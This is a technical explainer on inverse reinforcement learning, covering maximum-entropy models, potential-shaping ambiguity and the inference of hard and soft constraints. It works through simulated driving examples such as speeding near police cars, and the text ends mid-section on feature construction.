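# Recovering context-dependent rewards and hard constraints from human demonstrations with inverse reinforcement learning

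## How a reward is inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what someone is trying to achieve from how they act. The methods start from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and actions by a person or a trained program. From these they produce a reward function, which gives each situation and action a number that is high for what the demonstrator seeks and low for what the demonstrator avoids. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function, and a program finds behaviour that earns a high reward by trial and error. This works for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but it works less well for driving. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) lists driving among the tasks that people perform easily but would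 struggle to specify.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem in 2000. By then, economists had spent over a decade on the closely related problem of inferring people's preferences from their choices over time, known as dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields arrived at nearly the same equations. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where a team fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

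Behaviour cloning, which trains a program to reproduce the demonstrated action in each situation, is simpler than inferring a reward. However, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a small error can lead to many more, and that a copied policy transfers badly to an environment with different dynamics. A reward can still apply when the dynamics change. On an icy road, a driver's old braking habits fail, but the driver still wants to arrive quickly and unhurt, and a program can work out new behaviour from that goal. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count this portability among the main reasons for inferring a reward.

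Many of the methods represent the reward as a weighted sum of measured properties of the situation, such as speed or the distance to the car ahead. This form poorly captures two ordinary parts of human conduct, context-dependent penalties and hard constraints. With a context-dependent penalty, speeding may be fine on an empty road but penalized beside a police car. A hard constraint forbids an act no matter how much it would gain.

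### A driving task as a decision process

In 2011 Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used a simulated three-lane highway. The car can change lanes and drive at up to four times the speed of traffic. The other vehicles hold a constant speed, and some belong to the police. Like nearly everyone in the field, they described the task as a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

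- States. A state holds everything about the present situation that bears on what happens next: here the car's lane and speed, and where the other vehicles are.
- Actions, such as changing lane, speeding up or holding steady.
- Transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action and not on the earlier history.
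- A discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of one now.
- The reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy maximises the expected discounted total:

E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The inverse problem leaves out the last of the five parts, the reward, and supplies demonstrations instead. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, defines the aim as finding the reward parameters that best explain the expert's behaviour. It calls the problem ill-posed because several rewards can lead to the same best policy. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, any driving is optimal.

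### Rewards as weighted sums

Researchers usually narrow the search by choosing features in advance. A feature f is a number that anyone can compute from the state and action, and the reward is then

r(s, a) = θ₁f₁(s, a) + θ₂f₂(s, a) + … + θₖfₖ(s, a)

Only the weights θ remain unknown. The total reward of a trip is the same weighted sum applied to the trip's feature counts, which are the discounted totals of each feature along the way. Gleave and Toyer explain that if a learner drives with the same expected feature counts as the demonstrator, it gets the same expected reward under the true weights, even if those weights are unknown.

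The guarantee holds only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. For example, two features might be "driving fast" and "police car near", each equal to 1 or 0. Driving fast adds the same θ_fast to the reward on the open road and beside the police car, so no choice of weights can reward speed in one place and penalize it in the other. A third feature, equal to 1 only when both conditions hold, would fix this, but someone would have to think of the exception in advance. A nonlinear reward instead lets the method learn such combinations from the given features.

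### The maximum-entropy model

Real drivers are inconsistent, so a method also needs an account of how reward turns into imperfect behaviour. The usual one comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For a path ζ with feature counts f_ζ, they set

P(ζ) = exp(θ · f_ζ) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) adds up the exponentials over all possible paths, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, about 2.7.

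The formula follows from the principle of maximum entropy. Many distributions over paths would reproduce the demonstrator's average feature counts, and the principle selects the most spread-out one, which adds no assumptions beyond those averages. To fit the weights, the algorithm starts with a guess, computes the expected feature counts under it, and compares them with the demonstrated counts. It raises the weight of any feature with a higher count in the demonstrations, lowers the weight of any with a lower count, and repeats until the counts match. Each round is a step of gradient ascent on the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the demonstrations.

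Listing every path is hopeless on a real road network, so the computation works one decision at a time. It uses two quantities. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing as the model predicts. V(s) is the "soft" value of being in state s:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(next state)]

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

P(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

In ordinary planning V(s) would be the largest of the Q values. Here it is a smoothed maximum to which every action contributes a little. A planner computes the values backwards from the end of the trip. The resulting behaviour is nearly deterministic when one action is far better than the rest and close to random when they are about equal. The log-likelihood of a set of demonstrations D is then a sum over every recorded decision:

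log P(D | r) = Σ ( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

This last expression does not require a weighted sum. Gleave and Toyer note that a neural network or any other nonlinear function can replace r. The feature-matching justification then no longer applies, but they report that the method still seems to work well in practice.

The path formula and the decision-by-decision version agree when the outcome of every action is certain, but they can differ when outcomes depend on chance. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a choice between a safe detour and a shortcut that has a 50 per cent chance of ending in a loss of 100. Inserting the transition probabilities into the path formula treats the lucky outcome as something the traveller can choose for a fixed penalty of log 2, and the formula can therefore predict that the traveller will take the shortcut. The decision-by-decision version, which Ziebart published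 in 2010 under the name maximum causal entropy, avoids this mistake because the traveller in it chooses only actions, not outcomes. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes many current methods as resting on the maximum-entropy principle, in one version or the other.

Economists use the same choice probabilities, called the logit model, but interpret the randomness differently. In their account, as Rawat and Rust describe it, each person always chooses the best option, and the choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything the person sees. Gleave and Toyer treat the same variation as random mistakes. The probabilities are identical under both interpretations, but their meaning differs, because an act that looks like a mistake may have had a reason that no feature records. People also make mistakes of kinds that neither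 interpretation covers.

### One choice with numbers

Suppose a driver comes up behind a police car and can either hold back or speed past. Suppose also that nothing later in the trip depends on the choice, so that Q is just the immediate reward. The driver meets this situation ten times and holds back in nine of them. The model ties the odds to the difference in value:

log [ P(hold back) / P(speed) ] = Q(hold back) − Q(speed)

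The odds of holding back are 9 to 1, and log 9 is about 2.2, so speeding past the police car gives this driver about 2.2 units less reward than holding back. If Q(hold back) = 0 and Q(speed) = −2.2, then V = log(1 + 0.11) = 0.105 and P(hold back) = exp(−0.105) = 0.90, as observed. Other penalties fit the ten decisions worse. The log-likelihood is −3.3 at a penalty of 2.2, −6.9 with no penalty, and −5.1 at a penalty of 5, which makes the one instance of speeding too unlikely.

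The same driver also makes ten decisions on an open road and speeds in eight of them. The log-odds of speeding there are log 4, or about 1.4. The context-dependent penalty is the difference between the two log-odds, roughly 3.6. A weighted sum with a single weight for speed cannot represent both preferences. It pools the twenty decisions, nine of them fast, and predicts speeding 45 per cent of the time in either place, whereas the driver sped 80 per cent of the time on the open road and 10 per cent of the time near the police car.

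The driver's choices do not fully determine the reward. Adding the same constant to both values changes nothing, because behaviour determines only the difference between them. The unit is also arbitrary. The equations above set the logit model's noise scale to 1, but at a scale of 2 the same nine-to-one record would imply a penalty of 4.4. If the driver had held back all ten times, no finite penalty would fit best. The likelihood would keep rising slightly as the penalty grew, so a penalty of 20 would fit about as well as one of 200 or an outright ban.

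### Constraints and the unstated part of a task

To represent a ban directly, researchers use a constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost c(s, a), never negative, and a budget α. The policy must now maximise expected reward while keeping the expected total cost within the budget:

E[ c(s₀, a₀) + γ c(s₁, a₁) + γ² c(s₂, a₂) + … ] ≤ α

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes hard constraints from soft ones by the budget, α. If α is zero, the constraint is hard, and the policy can never take an action that has a cost, whatever the reward. If α is above zero, the constraint is soft, and single actions or trips may exceed the budget as long as the average does not. For example, if each instance of speeding past a police car has a cost of 1, the budget is 0.1 and there is no discounting, the driver may do it once in every ten trips,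 or ten times in one trip out of a hundred, which is not what most people mean by "never".

Constraint inference, also called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, recovers the constraint from demonstrations. It normally takes the rest of the reward, called the nominal reward (for example, minus the travel time), as given. This is because, as Liu and colleagues explain in their survey, many combinations of reward and constraint would account for the same demonstrations, and fixing one makes the other easier to infer.

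The division matches how people give instructions. Anwar and colleagues observe that most tasks have the form "do this" while not doing certain other things, and that the "do this" half is often easy to write as a formula. People mostly leave the other half unsaid. Someone who asks a human driver to get across town quickly does not add that the driver should avoid hitting pedestrians. A reinforcement-learning system lacks this background understanding, so if its reward depends only on travel time, it will minimise travel time without regard for pedestrians. The unstated rules matter to people who want AI systems to follow human intentions because a system can follow its instructions exactly and still do something that the person giving them would never have allowed. Demonstrations can help reveal these rules, since careful people follow them even when they do not list them.

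One illustration is a cartoon with two bridges. The shorter route crosses the lower bridge, where there is a lion that the simulator leaves out, so the expert takes the longer route over the upper bridge. This looks like a mistake under the nominal reward, which is evidence of a missing constraint. In the maximum-entropy model, a hard constraint sets the probability of every path that breaks it to zero and shares the freed probability among the remaining paths. If these are the only two routes and the lower bridge earns one unit more than the upper, the unconstrained model expects the expert to take the upper bridge only 27 per cent of the time. If the lower bridge is forbidden, this rises to 100 per cent, so a ban explains repeated upper-bridge crossings much better. The same reasoning could justify forbidding everything the expert happened not to do, so the methods also look for the smallest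 set of constraints that explains the behaviour.

The inferred constraint depends heavily on the nominal reward. If that reward omits something the demonstrator merely dislikes, such as a steep hill, the method can account for the dislike only through the constraint, and so treats a preference as a prohibition. Context adds a further difficulty, because what is forbidden changes with the situation. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that drivers settle on an implicit speed limit and a minimum gap according to traffic, weather and social norms.

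### How tests score a recovered reward or constraint

When experimenters know the true reward, they can judge a recovered reward by how much true reward its policy loses compared with the best policy. This is sounder than comparing the two rewards number by number, which Arora and Doshi explain is misleading. Doubling a reward or adding a constant leaves the best policy unchanged, while two rewards that differ in only a few places may produce quite different behaviour. Counting the states in which two policies disagree is not much better, since it gives a critical mistake the same weight as a trivial one.

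Expected value difference measures how much true reward is lost by acting on the recovered reward. Levine and colleagues find the best policy under the recovered reward, measure how much true reward it earns, and subtract that from what the best policy under the true reward earns. A wrong reward can still score zero, meaning no loss, if it happens to produce the right driving on the test roads. The calculation also requires the true reward, so nobody can do it for recorded human traffic.

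Feature-expectation distance measures how far the learner's average feature counts are from the demonstrator's, and it can be computed from behaviour alone. It does not capture which features occur together. The pooled model from the worked example speeds in nine decisions out of twenty, exactly as often as the driver, and its distance on the two features "fast" and "police near" would be zero. But it speeds past police cars four and a half times as often as the driver did.

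Held-out likelihood is the probability that a fitted model gives to recorded behaviour that was not used to fit it, usually reported as an average logarithm. Ziebart and colleagues used it on data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose vehicles covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. On 7,403 held-out trips, their model averaged −6.85, against −7.91 for a rival model that scored each turn separately, which makes a typical trip nearly three times as probable under their model. Their model's predicted routes matched 79 per cent of the distance of the real routes, but assuming that drivers took the fastest route matched 72 per cent, so a good match on everyday trips is weak evidence about the finer parts of a reward. Held-out likelihood also does not show what people would do if conditions changed. Rawat and Rust give the extreme case, in which the reward is set to the logarithm of the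 observed action probabilities. This reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but it differs from the true reward and fails in a new environment.

Liu and colleagues' benchmark adopts two scores for constraints. The first is the violation rate, the share of trips in which a policy breaks the true constraint. It counts a trip with one brief lapse the same as a trip full of them, and it is zero for a car that never moves. The second is the reward collected before any violation, which is low for such a car. A low reward may also result from an early violation, and this score does not distinguish that from needless caution. Both scores require the true constraint. Nobody knows the exact constraints that human drivers observe, so the benchmark uses imposed constraints, which the experimenters build into a task, and trains artificial experts to respect them.

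Any of these scores can be used in a transfer test, which applies the recovered reward or constraint in a setting other than the one where it was learned. Levine and colleagues scored each reward on its original environment and on four new random ones. A reward that depended on incidental features of the first road would score well there and poorly on the others. Such a test covers only the kind of change that the experimenters make. Success in new traffic on the same sort of highway is little evidence that a reward will work for a different vehicle, and a change like that can have a large effect. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment by Fu and colleagues in which a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. A policy trained purely to imitate failed completely, while a reward built for transfer let the robot learn to crawl.

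## Theory: what demonstrations can reveal about rewards and constraints

A recovered reward can reproduce every demonstration and still fail in a new setting, because many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. Collecting more demonstrations does not solve this, because some of the ambiguity would remain even if we knew the demonstrator's policy exactly.

### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

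The extreme case is the zero reward, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still gives as an example of why the problem is ill-posed. The maximum-entropy model mostly rules it out. Under a zero reward, the model predicts a driver will choose at random, so a driver who holds back nine times out of ten is evidence against a zero reward.

A constant added to every reward is harder to detect. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that the constant matters when behaviour affects how long the trip lasts. Suppose a driver loses 1 unit per minute until arrival. Adding 2 to the reward for every minute turns the loss into a gain of 1, so the best policy is never to arrive.

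In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a larger family of harmless-looking changes, known as potential shaping. Choose any number η(s) for each state, and replace the reward r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + η(s) − γ E[η(next state)]

Each step adds η of the current state to the driver's reward and subtracts the discounted η of the next state. The subtracted amount is added back one step later, so over a whole trip the η terms cancel except for that of the starting state, which no action can change. Every policy's total reward changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

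Potential shaping can turn a context-dependent penalty into a bonus without changing the driver's behavior under the original dynamics. Suppose that holding back keeps the driver behind the police car, speeding past leads to a clear road, and γ is 0.9. The true reward is 0 for holding back and −2.2 for speeding past. If η is 3 behind the police car and 0 on the clear road, the shaped reward is 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3 for holding back and −2.2 + 3 = 0.8 for speeding past. The driver still behaves exactly as before because being behind the police car at the next step is now worth an extra 2.7 after discounting. The two rewards can favor different actions when the dynamics change. For example, if the police car is about to turn off, the road will be clear whatever the driver does. The true reward still makes speeding 2.2 units worse than holding back, but the shaped reward makes it 0.5 units better.

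Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that potential shaping is the only ambiguity left in the reward under the maximum-entropy model when the noise scale is known and the expert's policy covers every situation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that more data cannot remove this ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends Cao and colleagues' result to continuous states and actions. It also covers situations that the expert never reaches, such as meeting an ambulance when the demonstrations include none, where the reward could be anything.

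Demonstrations can sometimes determine a reward up to a constant if it depends only on the state, and not on the action. According to the lecture note, they do so if only a constant η changes the reward equally for all actions in each state. Whether this condition holds depends on the transition probabilities. A penalty for speeding near the police depends on both the action and the context, so this result could apply to it only if the state included the car's speed.

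Demonstrations can also determine the reward when combined with outside knowledge. Rawat and Rust cite a 2026 result by van der Laan and colleagues that the reward is fully determined if some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state. For instance, if keeping pace with traffic were worth zero everywhere, the rewards of all other actions would follow from the driver's choices. But if the driver dislikes crawling along behind a police car, the assumption is false there, and the method will misjudge every other action in that situation.

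### Choosing among the rewards that remain

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study how to use demonstrations that don't identify a single reward. They work with the feasible set, which contains every reward consistent with the data. They first fix the intended use, such as planning in a new environment, and then choose the policy whose worst-case loss across the set is smallest. Most algorithms instead pick one reward from the set arbitrarily and plan as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for that use, so the same demonstrations can be informative enough for one use and useless for another.

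Suppose a driver never speeds past police cars, although doing so would save time worth 1 unit. If the driver always picks the best option, the penalty for speeding is at least 1, and we assume it is at most 10. In a new situation, speeding past a police car would save time worth 4. Not speeding then loses 3 units if the penalty is 1, while speeding loses 6 if the penalty is 10. The policy with the smallest worst-case expected loss speeds a third of the time, which gives an expected loss of 2 in either case. This is a sensible hedge between two possible preferences, but a poor way to treat a rule that may be absolute, because the policy breaks the rule a third of the time.

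In the other paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli argue that picking an arbitrary reward is too optimistic and that guarding against the worst one can be too cautious. They propose choosing the policy that does best on average across the possible rewards. Because expected total reward is linear in the reward function, this is the best policy for the average reward, or centroid. In the police example, weighting all penalties from 1 to 10 equally gives an average of 5.5, and the driver does not speed. If the assumed maximum were 6, the average would be 3.5, and the driver would speed.

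Some such limit is unavoidable because the feasible set is unbounded. Equal weighting can also treat some experts as more likely than others before any demonstrations are seen, because the rewards that make one policy optimal may take up more volume within the limits than those that make another optimal. Lazzati and Metelli reshape the set of rewards so that those supporting each policy take up the same volume, and they derive a formula for the centroid that needs only recorded demonstrations. Reshaping removes this bias, but it cannot add information about how much temptation the driver would resist, which is needed to distinguish a strong dislike from a ban.

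### A ban and a penalty that explain the same detour

Constraint inference usually nests three optimisation problems: choosing the cost function, choosing how heavily to weight it, and finding the best policy. It would be unnecessary if a penalty in the reward could replace the hard constraint. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask whether it can, and find a trade-off between simpler computation and results that generalise.

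In their survey, Liu and colleagues use two routes to illustrate the difficulty of telling a hard constraint from a penalty. The shortest route passes through a particular state and earns 10. The next shortest avoids that state and earns 9. The expert always takes the longer route. A ban on the state would explain this choice, but so would a penalty just over 1 for entering it. A penalty of 1.1, for example, would reduce the shortest route's reward to 8.9, slightly less than the longer route's 9.

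If the shortcut's value rises to 15, it is still worth 13.9 after the penalty, so a program that learned the penalty takes the shortcut, while one that learned the ban keeps to the detour. The survey's own variation instead lowers the detour's value slightly, to 8.8. The penalised shortcut is then worth more than the detour, so again only the program that learned the ban keeps to the detour.

The example shows that the two explanations can lead to different behavior, but it doesn't show which is correct, because the original demonstrations would look the same under either. If the expert merely disliked the state by 1.1 units, the expert too would take a shortcut worth 15, and the ban would lose 4.9 units.

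The example also assumes an expert who makes no mistakes. In the maximum-entropy model, a penalty of 1.1 makes the two routes almost equally attractive, so the expert would take the detour only 52 per cent of the time. The probability of ten detours in a row would be about 1 in 630 with that penalty, but 83 per cent with a penalty of 5. Repeated detours are therefore evidence for a penalty well above the minimum, but they set no upper limit on it, as with the driver who held back all ten times.

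### Experts who may break the rule some of the time

The two-route example involves an absolute ban, and matters are worse with a soft constraint. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved two results about experts acting under soft constraints in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*.

In some constrained problems, any reward that inverse reinforcement learning could infer from the expert also has optimal policies that break the constraint. For example, suppose a driver makes a single choice between speeding and holding back, and nothing later depends on it. Speeding earns a reward of 1, holding back earns 0, and the constraint allows speeding at most half the time. The best permitted policy is to speed exactly half the time.

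Without a constraint, this mixture is optimal only if speeding and holding back have the same reward. If either had a higher reward, the only optimal policy would be to always take that action. But when the rewards are equal, constant speeding is just as good as the mixture. In their proof, Lindner and colleagues also limit holding back to half the time, which makes the fifty-fifty mixture the only permitted policy.

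Under the inferred reward, the safe policy is one of many that tie for best, so a planner might happen to choose it. But standard planning algorithms usually return a policy with one fixed action per state, and in Lindner and colleagues' version every such policy breaks a constraint.

Lindner and colleagues also show that when several tasks share a constraint, there may be no single penalty that can replace it when added to each task's known reward. Suppose speeding earns a reward of 1 on an ordinary day and 3 when the driver is late, and the driver may speed at most half the time on either day. The driver then speeds half the time on both days. To make that behaviour optimal, a penalty must exactly cancel the benefit of speeding, so it must be 1 on the ordinary day and 3 on the late one. In effect, a penalty that replaces a budget has to rise with the value of whatever the budget limits.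 Their proof uses benefits of 0 and 1.

### How large a penalty a hard constraint needs

Both proofs require a budget above zero. With a budget of zero, a sufficiently large penalty produces the same behaviour as the constraint in the same environment, if the problem is finite and at least one policy obeys the rule.

The reason is that a finite problem has only finitely many deterministic policies, which fix one action per state. For each deterministic policy that breaks the rule, dividing the extra reward it earns over the best permitted policy by its expected cost gives the penalty per unit of cost that would cancel its advantage. Any penalty above the largest of these numbers makes every such policy worse than the best permitted one. The same holds for random mixtures that include rule-breaking policies, because a mixture's return is an average of the returns of deterministic policies.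 In the speeding example with a complete ban, any penalty above 1 is enough.

Longer tasks need larger penalties. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) finds a large enough penalty by comparing the most reward an unsafe action could lead to with the least a safe one guarantees. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and γ is 0.9, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so a penalty above 10 on each forbidden act is enough, as long as the driver can always continue safely. At γ = 0.99, the figure is 100.

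Chance raises the requirement further, because an agent might accept a small risk of disaster for a modest gain. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derived a penalty for tasks that end on reaching either a goal or an unsafe state. Apart from a lower limit on its size, the penalty is

(highest reward − lowest reward) × D / C

Here D is the longest expected time that any policy takes to finish. C, called controllability, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It is 1 in a deterministic task and approaches 0 as the outcome depends more on chance. If rewards range from −1 to 0 and D is 20 steps, the penalty is 20 when C is 1 and 200 when C is 0.1. The aim is to minimize the probability of an unsafe ending, and that minimum may not be zero. In a task where some risk is unavoidable, a strict ban would rule out every policy.

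A penalty can represent a hard constraint, but the size it needs depends on the rewards and the environment. A penalty that prevents speeding on one road may be too small on a longer or more slippery one. An engineer can add a wide margin, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that larger penalties slow learning. The engineer has to choose the margin, because an expert who never breaks the rule behaves the same under any penalty large enough to prevent violations.

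### Constrained experts in the maximum-entropy model

The tie between safe and unsafe policies in Lindner and colleagues' first result disappears if the model of the expert includes the right kind of randomness. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) compared constrained experts with and without entropy regularisation. Entropy regularisation adds a term to the objective that favours spreading probability across actions, which produces the choice probabilities of the maximum-entropy model.

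Without the extra term, they get the same tie. In their example, one action has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and a constraint allows the first action at most three-quarters of the time. The matching penalty is exactly 1, which cancels the first action's advantage and makes every policy optimal, including those that break the constraint.

With entropy regularisation, a penalty does reproduce the constrained policy. Suppose that speeding earns 2, holding back earns 0, and the driver may again speed at most 75 per cent of the time. Without the constraint, the driver would speed 88 per cent of the time, so the constraint reduces speeding to 75 per cent. An unconstrained driver with a reward of log 3, or about 1.1, for speeding would also speed 75 per cent of the time, and this is that driver's only optimal policy. A penalty of about 0.9 therefore has the same effect as the constraint. Schlaginhaufen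 and Kamgarpour prove more generally that, under mild conditions, subtracting each constraint cost from the reward with a suitable weight gives an unconstrained problem with exactly the same solution.

This equivalence holds only for the original task. If speeding becomes worth 3 instead of 2, the constrained driver still speeds 75 per cent of the time, but a driver with the old penalty of 0.9 speeds 89 per cent of the time. Lindner and colleagues' second result therefore also holds under this model. If the constraint no longer applies, say on a closed test track, the penalised reward produces too little speeding: still 75 per cent, compared with 88 per cent under the true reward.

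A constraint can also make the reward impossible to identify, even for an observer who knows the constraint exactly. The 75 per cent limit makes a driver at that limit behave the same way whether they value speeding at 1.1, 2 or 20 units. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this happens generally when the expert uses the whole budget. The usual guarantee of recovering the reward up to potential shaping then no longer holds.

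They also show that a recovered reward is guaranteed to transfer to any small change in the dynamics and every possible budget only if the data determine it up to a constant. Potential shaping alone is enough to violate this condition, as in the example of the police car that turns off. One remedy is to restrict the features in advance so that no combination of them can reproduce a shaping term or a safety cost. This works if the true reward can be expressed with those features, which is hard to know beforehand when the goal is to discover exceptions that nobody listed.

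Their 2023 experiment used a grid of 36 cells, in which an expert earned 0.5 per step in two cells and had to limit its time in two other areas. The algorithms received the expert's exact behaviour rather than a sample. One algorithm was given the constraints and had features only for the 20 boundary cells. It recovered the reward almost perfectly and lost practically nothing when the experimenters lifted the constraints. Another ignored the constraints and had a feature for every cell. Its loss, which counts both reward and the entropy term, was 0.010 with the constraints in force and 0.59 without them. The result confirms that a learned reward can include the effect of a constraint and then produce the wrong behaviour in a new setting. The experiment tested this only by removing constraints, where the danger is inefficiency. It did not test stronger incentives to break them, where the danger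 is a violation. The successful algorithm also did not have to infer the constraints.

### Which constraints fit the demonstrations

Many constraints can explain the same expert's behavior, so inferring the constraint separately still leaves ambiguity. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define a feasible set for constraints much like the one for rewards. It contains the cost functions that make the expert's policy optimal under the known reward while ruling out as few actions as possible.

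To find these cost functions, they compare the expert's choice with the available alternatives. If an alternative earns more, it must break the constraint, like the shorter route over the lion's bridge. If it earns less, we can't tell from its absence in the demonstrations whether it is forbidden, because the expert had no reason to take it anyway. In their informal account, Yue, Li and Liu also treat an unused route of equal value as forbidden, but their formal conditions do not require this. A perfectly rational expert could leave such a route unused even if it were allowed, because either route would be optimal. In the maximum-entropy model, repeated avoidance is evidence of a ban, because an expert free to use two equally good routes would take a given one ten times in a row with a probability of only about 1 in 1,000.

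Under a hard constraint, an act with a cost of 1 is just as forbidden as one with a cost of 50, so only the location of the costs matters. A soft constraint leaves more freedom in the choice of cost function, which can include a term of the same form as potential shaping. Yue and colleagues also assume that an expert under a soft constraint always takes the same action in a given state, so their result does not cover the driver who speeds half the time.

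Adding a third route shows why fewer bans are preferable. Suppose three routes earn 10, 9 and 4, and the expert always takes the one worth 9. With no bans, the maximum-entropy model gives that choice a probability of 27 per cent. Banning the route worth 10 raises this to 99.3 per cent, and also banning the route worth 4 adds only 0.7 percentage points. Over ten trips, the first ban adds about 13 to the log-likelihood and the second less than 0.1. The method in Liu and colleagues' survey subtracts a fixed amount for each ban, so it keeps the first and normally drops the second. Search algorithms for large problems apply the same principle.

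However, a small set of bans is not necessarily safe. The route worth 4 might cross a collapsed bridge. The expert's behaviour cannot reveal this, because the expert had a better route anyway, and the smallest constraint set does not ban it. If roadworks later close the route worth 9, a program with only the first ban will drive to the bridge.

Lindner and colleagues make the opposite choice and permit only what the demonstrations support. If several experts obey the same constraints, any random mixture of their policies obeys them too, because its expected costs are averages of theirs. The method therefore allows only policies whose average feature counts match such a mixture. This guarantees safety if all the demonstrations are safe and the costs are weighted sums of the chosen features. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of policies could offer the same guarantee without further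 assumptions. However, the method can be more cautious than necessary. If one driver never speeds and another speeds 40 per cent of the time, it allows speeding from 0 to 40 per cent of the time, even if the true limit is 50 per cent. Demonstrations with more varied goals would widen the range.

Even a correctly inferred ban may not transfer to a system with different dynamics. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) points out that careful experts avoid both failure and every state from which failure has become unavoidable, and that constraint inference recovers this larger region. For example, a car speeding towards a wall can no longer stop once it is within a certain distance, which depends on the brakes and the road surface. A constraint learned on a dry road would let a car get too close on ice, and one learned on ice would be too strict on a dry road.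 The survey's claim that a ban works regardless of the dynamics therefore applies to a ban on hitting the wall, but not to the wider margin that drivers keep. The paper suggests collecting demonstrations under several different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the region that all of them forbid. Each added vehicle with better brakes would shrink that region towards the wall itself, and a planner could then work out the right margin for each new car.

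## Simulated drivers with a known nonlinear reward

When experimenters generate demonstrations from a reward they wrote, they can check the recovered reward against the true one. To test the recovery of context-dependent penalties, several groups have used the police-car task, which Levine and colleagues set on their three-lane highway. The driver should go as fast as possible but not exceed twice the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle.

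The other vehicles all travel at speed 1, so the rule concerns speeds 3 and 4. Each of these vehicles is either police or civilian, and either a car or a motorcycle. The learning program receives the simulated driver's own lane and speed, and the distances to the nearest vehicle of each kind ahead and behind in each lane. Most of these features are irrelevant to the rule, and none of them combines speed with a distance.

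### Why a weighted sum cannot express the rule

Let F be 1 when the car drives at speed 3 or 4, and 0 otherwise. Let P be 1 when a police vehicle is within two car-lengths, and 0 otherwise. A weighted sum of the two, with a constant, is

r = θ₀ + θ_F F + θ_P P

As in the earlier example, speeding adds θ_F to the reward whether or not police are near, so θ_F would have to be both positive and negative. Measuring speed and distance more finely does not solve this. If the reward is any function g of speed plus any function h of the distance to the police, driving at 4 instead of 2 changes the reward by g(4) − g(2) at every distance. The proof therefore covers every reward that is a sum of separate effects, even if those effects are nonlinear.

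The missing feature is the product of the two, FP, which here gets a weight of −3:

r = F − 3FP

Slow driving now earns 0 everywhere. Speeding earns 1 away from the police and 1 − 3 = −2 near them. In an isolated choice, a maximum-entropy driver with this reward speeds 73 per cent of the time away from the police and 12 per cent of the time near them.

The repaired reward is still a weighted sum, but of a longer list of features, and a person or an algorithm has to find the right feature to add. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) describes the highway with 31 yes-or-no features: 4 for speed, 3 for lane and 24 for distances. These form 465 pairs. If a combination can require, exclude or ignore each feature, there are 3³¹ combinations, or about 600 trillion.

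The proof covers only the reward for a single step, but a planner also accounts for where the car will be later. A weighted sum can therefore slow the car near police for the wrong reason. If θ_P is positive, the car gains reward by staying close to the police vehicle, which it can do by slowing to match its speed. If θ_P is negative, speeding near police becomes more rewarding because it gets the car away sooner. At speed 2 the car needs four steps to gain four car-lengths on a police vehicle, and at speed 4 it needs fewer than two. With a linear reward, the car may thus reproduce some of the demonstrated slowing on one road but follow a police car indefinitely on another.

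### Building features out of other features

*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) automated the search for useful combinations of features. Its method starts from a large collection of simple features and joins the relevant ones with "and" to form logical conjunctions.

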